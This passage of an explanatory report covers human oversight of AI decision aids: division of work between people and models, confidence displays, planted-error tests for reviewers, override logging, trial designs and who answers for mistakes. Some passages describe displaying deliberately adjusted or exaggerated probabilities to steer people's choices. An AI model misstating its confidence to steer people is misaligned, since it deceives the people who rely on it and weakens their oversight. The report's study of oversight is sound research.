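| People decide after seeing the exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide after seeing one of three levels | 72.5% |
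| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Showing people its estimates helped them, but they did even better when the AI handled the clear cases alone. In the remaining cases, seeing the estimate made almost no difference, because an estimate near 50% contains little information.

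In Agarwal and colleagues' study, three levels worked as well as exact percentages, so the Swedish display probably didn't fail just because it had only two colours. The study gave each level as a probability (24%, 57% or 81%), so people knew what it meant, whereas the orange mark on the Swedish display didn't give dispatchers a probability.

People may add less as AI improves. In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues predicted how accurate decisions would be if people worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model that was right 86.4% of the time with web access. If people made every decision after seeing its estimates, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of work would give people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7% accuracy. These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to the older model's.

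### Learning what a percentage is worth

People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated display if they find out quickly whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and got the result immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

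| How the AI's confidence behaved | Correct, first 10 trials | Correct, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to adjust for confidence that was consistently too high or too low. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who faced it never learned to use it well. The task was unusually easy to learn from, because confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Ambulance dispatchers have a weaker signal and may never find out which patient was sicker.

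Nizri and colleagues adjusted the probabilities a model displays to suit the way people read them. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and low ones as higher. If people react to 90% as though it were 80%, a system could display 90% when the real chance is 80%. In tests with rain forecasts and loan decisions, calibration alone didn't bring people's choices much closer to the model's predictions, but the adjustment did. People reported no more trust in the adjusted model, so a survey of trust would not have detected the effect.

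People can agree more closely with a model without making better decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), however, participants gave more accurate final answers after seeing deliberately modified advice than after seeing the original, in experiments covering four tasks with 50 people each. Exaggerated confidence can help people who would otherwise give good advice too little weight. It would mislead an operator who already gave advice the right weight, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the benefit might fade once people learned that the numbers were exaggerated.

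### Warnings and explanations

Warnings have worked well when they identified the cases that needed more caution. In the experiments in *Warnings and Endorsements*, people adjusted an AI's predictions by similar amounts for ordinary cases and for cases unlike its training data, although the unusual cases needed larger adjustments. A warning on unusual cases brought their answers 35% closer to the best possible prediction on average. A message endorsing the AI on ordinary cases brought them 28% closer, and using both brought them 49% closer. An ambulance service could similarly flag a kind of call that was rare in its risk model's training data, even if the model's confidence was high.

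The evidence on general warnings that an aid can be wrong is more mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which such warnings reduced people's tendency to take on an AI's bias. But the students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its false instructions. A general warning may make people more cautious, but it doesn't help them identify which recommendations are wrong.

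Explanations seem to help more when people can check them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help, and found that the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty didn't change how much people reported relying on the AI or how confident they were in their decisions. They were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high, whether or not they got an explanation. The two studies measured different things, so they don't prove that citing evidence works better than explaining uncertainty, but evidence gives people something to compare with what they know.

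Air traffic controllers already get some of this knowledge without a special display. According to *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), they learn from experience and from colleagues in which unusual cases they should check a tool's output. They understand how their tools work and compare one tool with another when in doubt. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone.

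### When the computer gives no recommendation

A system can also hide recommendations that are likely to be wrong. Designers often assume that people will then decide as they would have without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who read descriptions of hospital patients with severe breathing problems. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, any of which might be present.

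Jabbour and colleagues first had all the clinicians assess three patients without AI. For the next six patients, some clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The researchers then compared decisions about the conditions for which the system would hide its prediction.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
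|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, as a share of cases without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, as a share of cases with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. They may also have concentrated on the conditions whose predictions they could still see. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 13 points among the rest, but the experienced group also differed in age and training.

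The result matters for the Swedish estimate of 71.8%, which assumes that dispatchers would decide the low-confidence cases as they did in the trial, when they could see an orange recommendation and followed it four times out of five. If the screen showed no recommendation in those cases, dispatchers might choose differently, and possibly less well.

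## Designing and testing human oversight of AI decision aids

The clinicians whose screens hid the AI's prediction still decided differently from clinicians working without AI. An organisation therefore can't predict from a system's accuracy how its operators will use it, and has to test the operators and the system together. A hypothetical home-care service shows how it might do this.

The service has 400 visits booked each day and is always slightly short of carers. Overnight, software proposes which visits to make and which to postpone by a day, using care plans, medical records and the date of each client's last visit. Coordinators can change the proposals from 7 a.m. until the carers set off at 9.

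### What the coordinators know and how good they are

The service should start by finding out what its coordinators know that isn't in the software's data. For two weeks, they write down a reason whenever they disagree with a proposal. Some of the reasons are facts that are easy to enter in a form, such as that a client's daughter is staying until Sunday, so the service adds fields for them. Others are harder to record, such as when a coordinator notices on the telephone that a normally chatty client sounds confused. Knowledge of this kind is the best reason for keeping a person in the decision.

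Next, the service measures the coordinators and the software separately. The coordinators decide 600 cases without seeing the software's proposals. The cases must be live so that the coordinators can ring the clients. Two nurses later judge from the visit notes which decision was right, without knowing whether it came from a coordinator or the software.

| Type of visit | Share of visits | Software right | Coordinators right |
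|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 85% | 93% | 87% |
| Client just home from hospital | 10% | 70% | 82% |
| New client | 5% | 65% | 75% |

The test uses 200 visits of each type, because a random sample of 600 visits would include only about 30 new clients, too few to distinguish 65% accuracy from 75%. Across all visits, the software is right 89.3% of the time and the coordinators 85.9%. If the software decided the routine visits and the coordinators decided the other two types, 91.0% of decisions would be right.

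Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much of a system's work people will need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. A service choosing between suppliers should compare how much review each product needs.

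### Choosing the arrangement and the pace

Screening suits the hospital and new-client visits, because the software can recognise them and the coordinators decide them better than it does. This sends the coordinators 60 cases a day.

On average, coordinators make worse decisions than the software about routine visits, but one of them may know that a particular client has run out of insulin. The service could limit overrides, as the vending-machine company did, but the limits should reflect the harm each mistake can do. Wrongly keeping a visit wastes an hour of a carer's time, while wrongly postponing one could leave somebody without medicine. Coordinators may therefore restore any visit if they give a reason, but may postpone no more than two a day that the software recommended keeping. Restoring a visit takes a carer away from another client, so the screen should show which client that is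 before the coordinator confirms.

The service bases its pace on the first test, in which careful decisions took four minutes, including a phone call. At 70% utilisation, each coordinator can handle 10.5 cases an hour, or 21 before the carers leave. Three coordinators can therefore handle 63 cases, enough for the 60 screened ones and almost nothing else. A fourth raises the total to 84, which leaves room for routine visits, random checks and tests. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for it (*Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI).

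### Planting errors

None of this shows whether coordinators notice when a proposal is wrong. The service can test this by planting errors in some proposals, which is better than relying on real errors because nobody knows how many of those there were.

In *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, testers establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy and introduce one known change. They then compare the results of a neutral request with those of an explicit instruction to look for errors. If coordinators catch far more errors when told to look, they have the skill but aren't using it in ordinary work.

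In the home-care service, a tester picks a client who certainly needs a visit today and changes the date of the last visit so that the software proposes postponing today's. A coordinator who opens the visit notes can see that the date is wrong. Whatever the coordinator does, the software restores the visit before the carers get their lists. Coordinators know that tests take place but not when. The ICO suggests a version of this called mystery shopping, in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

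An experiment with programmers shows why it isn't enough to ask people how carefully they check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they resolved only 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't resolve the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

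Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but they must have spent some of the extra time repairing it.

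Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that finding an error makes people more alert for a short time. If a service plants errors to test its coordinators and tells them about each one at once, they may therefore do better on the next test than they normally would. The service should space the tests out and give the results later.

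Testers must also count how often coordinators reject good proposals, since a coordinator who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Out of 1,000 routine proposals, 70 are wrong and 930 are right. A coordinator who caught 90% of the wrong ones but also reversed 10% of the right ones would correct 63 mistakes and make 93 new ones.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a coordinator catches 45 of 50 planted errors, or 90%. Luck plays a part in any sample this small, so the true rate could be higher or lower. A standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

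(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence.

| Planted errors caught | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% |

After 50 tests, the coordinator could be missing as many as one error in five or as few as one in 25. This result wouldn't show that the coordinator had met a required rate of at least 85%. It also wouldn't show that the coordinator was better than a colleague who caught 40, because that gap could easily be chance. The ICO asks organisations to write down the sample size, target rate and acceptable tolerance in a test plan, which makes it harder to declare a result good enough afterwards.

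At one planted error a day, each coordinator needs ten weeks to reach 50. Four coordinators together reach 200 in that time, enough for a fair estimate of the team's average, though the range would be wider than the table implies if they differed a lot in skill. Even a large test covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, so the random checks are meant to catch the others.

### Logging overrides with their outcomes

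The service should also record every override, the reason for it and what happened next. If a coordinator restores a visit and the client is fine, it is hard to tell whether the visit helped or could have waited. The service can get a rough answer by asking the carer, before they leave the house, whether the visit could have waited a day.

After three months, the log might contain 40 visits that coordinators restored because a client sounded unwell, and carers might have judged 31 of them urgent. It might contain another 50 restored because "we always go on Tuesdays", with only 10 judged urgent. The service would want more overrides of the first kind and fewer of the second, which it couldn't have learned from the total of 90 overrides alone.

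A log of overrides does not show which bad proposals coordinators accepted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends also auditing a sample of agreements and asking operators to document their reasons for agreeing. Documenting a reason for all 340 routine visits would take up the morning, so the home-care service should ask for reasons only in the sample. The book also recommends that overriding not harm an operator's career where managers measure throughput. Pressure to override matters too, because the freelancers who knew that an evaluator could see how often they followed an AI did so less often and made more mistakes. Managers should judge coordinators by outcomes and leave the override rate out of their appraisals.

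### Following operators over time

Coordinators' use of the software may improve or worsen between the first month and the sixth. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects, which are easiest to explain with invented results from month six.

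| Coordinators' experience of the software | Right decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 86% |
| Get it for the first time | 91% |
| Have had it throughout | 88% |
| Had it until now, then lose it | 83% |

The immediate effect is the gain from getting the software for the first time, 91 − 86 = 5 points. The habituation effect is the change as people get used to it, 88 − 91 = −3 points. The global effect is the sum of the two, 2 points, and most trials are designed to measure only this. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the software and people who never had it, 83 − 86 = −3 points. A negative figure suggests that the people who had the software have lost skill.

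The software helped a little overall, but it helped more at first, which points to refresher training or to showing proposals in fewer cases. A service that knew only the global effect would miss this decline. If the immediate effect were negative and habituation positive, coordinators would need practice before using the software on real clients.

To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning operators to have the software throughout, never have it, start using it at staggered dates, or stop using it at staggered dates. Many trials, including the Swedish ambulance trial, instead randomize case by case whether operators see the recommendation. But operators who see recommendations in half their cases may only partly develop the habits they would form with constant use.

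One model assumes that exposure makes people agree with the software more often, whether or not it is right. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time and constant exposure would eventually raise agreement by 20 percentage points. The extra agreement corrects more mistakes than it causes, so accuracy rises by 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 12 points. A long trial that shows recommendations in half the cases would measure only 6 of those 12 points. In the Swedish trial, compliance hardly changed over nearly four years, so the distortion there was probably small.

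The staggered design requires many operators. In simulations of this model, it estimated the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment only with about 175 operators or more when exposure had a strong influence, and with more than 800 when the influence was half as strong. A service with four coordinators is too small to run it, but several dozen services using the same software might be able to do so together.

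They should then assign the software to whole branches rather than to individual coordinators. If two coordinators draw on the same carers and only one has the software, that coordinator may get the last carer. The software would seem to improve decisions even though it had only moved the shortage to the other coordinator's clients. Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning by site wherever operators compete for limited resources, as they do in most allocation systems.

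### How far laboratory results carry over

Few organisations will test this thoroughly, so most will rely on published experiments. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on overseeing AI consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies in which people check artificial tasks. Four features of these controlled studies make their results hard to apply to real settings, and not all of them bias the results in the same direction.

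Many participants in experiments are students or online workers, who lack the private information and practised judgement of working staff. The experiments therefore probably underestimate what a good coordinator could add. These participants also have no position to defend, and may be more willing to take good advice than the veteran IT staff who trusted their own understanding more.

Errors are also far more common in the laboratory than at work. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set, and the aid given to Skitka's students failed in 12 of 100 events. Researchers need frequent errors to get enough data in an hour or two. But people who often see errors have a reason to keep looking for them, whereas a coordinator might see one bad proposal a week. Laboratory studies therefore probably overestimate how often people catch errors in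 systems that rarely fail. Planting errors at work has the same drawback if the service plants too many.

Participants' pay is a further difficulty in testing oversight. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. Researchers mostly set the pay by rule of thumb, and 52 studies mentioned a bonus, usually for accuracy. Only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. The few studies that varied pay had mixed results. In one, rewards changed how much people over-relied on the AI, while in another, the amount at stake had no effect on their trust in a model.

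Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which behaviour they want to encourage before choosing a payment, and report both. For oversight, the size of the bonus may matter less than what participants must do to earn it. A typical scheme pays a few cents for each right answer and treats all mistakes alike. In practice, a coordinator gets no bonus for a sensible postponement but may face a complaint, or an inquest, over a bad one. An experiment could come closer to these incentives by deducting much more for a missed emergency than for a wasted visit.

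Finally, most experiments last an hour or two, which is too short for people to learn the machine's weaknesses, or to become bored or lose a skill. Nobody can say in general whether the learning matters more than the boredom and loss of skill, and a particular service can find out only by running a longer trial.

### Two proposals for designing oversight

Two recent proposals cover parts of oversight that such tests leave out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written after a seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, law and philosophy, starts from the organisation. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of an AI system, and proposes judging it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

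The group wants at least three layers of human oversight. In the home-care service, a coordinator would correct single proposals in real time. An analyst would review results over weeks and might notice that the software postpones too many visits to people living alone, which no coordinator could see in one morning's cases. A compliance officer would enforce legal and contractual duties. For each layer, a template lists who is responsible, what information they get and what they can do about a problem. When the group tried the template on a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

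Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied how people experience the work of oversight. Twelve people who had marked university tests before had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises, each with 41 answers. Most began by re-marking everything themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. Participants were happier when they had a purpose of their own, such as making sure that no student failed because of an AI error.

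The participants then designed screens they would have preferred. Several grouped borderline answers together. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it tempted them to go through every test. Faas and colleagues derived 12 design considerations from these ideas and an existing theory of what makes work satisfying.

| Recommendation | Proposed by | What it rests on |
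|---|---|---|
| Tell overseers how certain the AI is | Both | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Help overseers find the cases that need them most | Both | Experiments on screening, which also found that people neglect unmarked cases |
| Invest in training to preserve expertise | Gaube and colleagues | Experiments on skill loss; much less evidence that training improves overrides |
| Separate real-time, systemic and compliance layers | Gaube and colleagues | Expert judgement |
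| Leave out the "accept" button for each case | Faas and colleagues | Workshop participants' ideas |
| Give overseers contact with colleagues and the people affected | Faas and colleagues | Workshop participants' wishes and a theory of work |

Neither group has shown that organisations following its advice catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on four examples, which showed that people could fill it in and found it useful. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many marking errors their participants caught, and they say the effects of their recommendations still need testing. The advice may still be right, and much of it is easy to try. For example, a service could give half its branches the screen without an "accept" button and compare how many planted errors each half catches.

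The button is worth testing because the evidence is mixed. Marking a test again is tedious, but it lets a person form a view before seeing the machine's, which several studies suggest improves decisions or protects skill. Screening can reduce the tedium while keeping this benefit for difficult cases. The home-care coordinators decide their 60 difficult cases from scratch and are not expected to go through the other 340 one by one.

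### Who answers for a mistake

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that a person's responsibility should depend on what the oversight arrangement allowed them to do. This matters when a client comes to harm after a postponed visit, because the coordinator whose name is on the decision is the easiest person to blame.

One classification of human oversight draws on computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can calculate, and treats the human as an outside source that a program can consult. It distinguishes three arrangements. In trivial monitoring, the person can only stop the program or let it finish. In endpoint action, the program consults the person once, and the answer becomes the output. In involved interaction, the program asks the person several questions and uses the answers in further calculations. A question counts only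 if different answers can lead to different results, so an organisation can't turn monitoring into involvement by adding questions whose answers the program ignores.

Chiodo and colleagues' main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, which they class as trivial monitoring. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when its sensors detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The driver was allegedly watching a phone, so she bore some of the blame. But even an attentive driver would have had to spot the danger without help from the car, and Chiodo and colleagues object that the law held the driver liable and not the company.

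They want regulators to say which arrangement a given use requires, and generally favour involved interaction because it gives people the most influence. They admit that the more often person and program exchange answers, the harder it becomes to say whose contribution caused any harm, even though we can learn more about how the two reached a decision. They call this trade-off unavoidable. Where nobody can separate the causes, they suggest that courts look to British asbestos cases, in which each employer paid in proportion to the worker's exposure while employed there, even though nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease.

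The trade-off may be milder for allocation systems than they suppose. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, the service can rerun the morning's allocation with one of the coordinator's answers changed and see whether the client would have got a visit. This is harder with an AI model whose answers vary between runs. They also base their preference for involved interaction on theory, and each extra question takes up some of the coordinator's limited time.

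The home-care service can settle much of the question of responsibility before anything goes wrong. A coordinator who had four minutes, a telephone and the authority to decide should be responsible for a careless decision on a screened case. The service should be responsible for routine visits that the software postponed and no coordinator had time to check, and for faults in the records it supplied. If the software was defective, its supplier should share responsibility.

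Planted errors help a service judge fairly whether a missed error was negligent. If careful coordinators catch 90% of planted wrong dates under normal conditions, the service knows that they will miss about one in ten. It has no grounds for treating a miss as negligence unless the coordinator skipped a check that the others make. The service chose to run the system at that error rate and could have paid for a second check.
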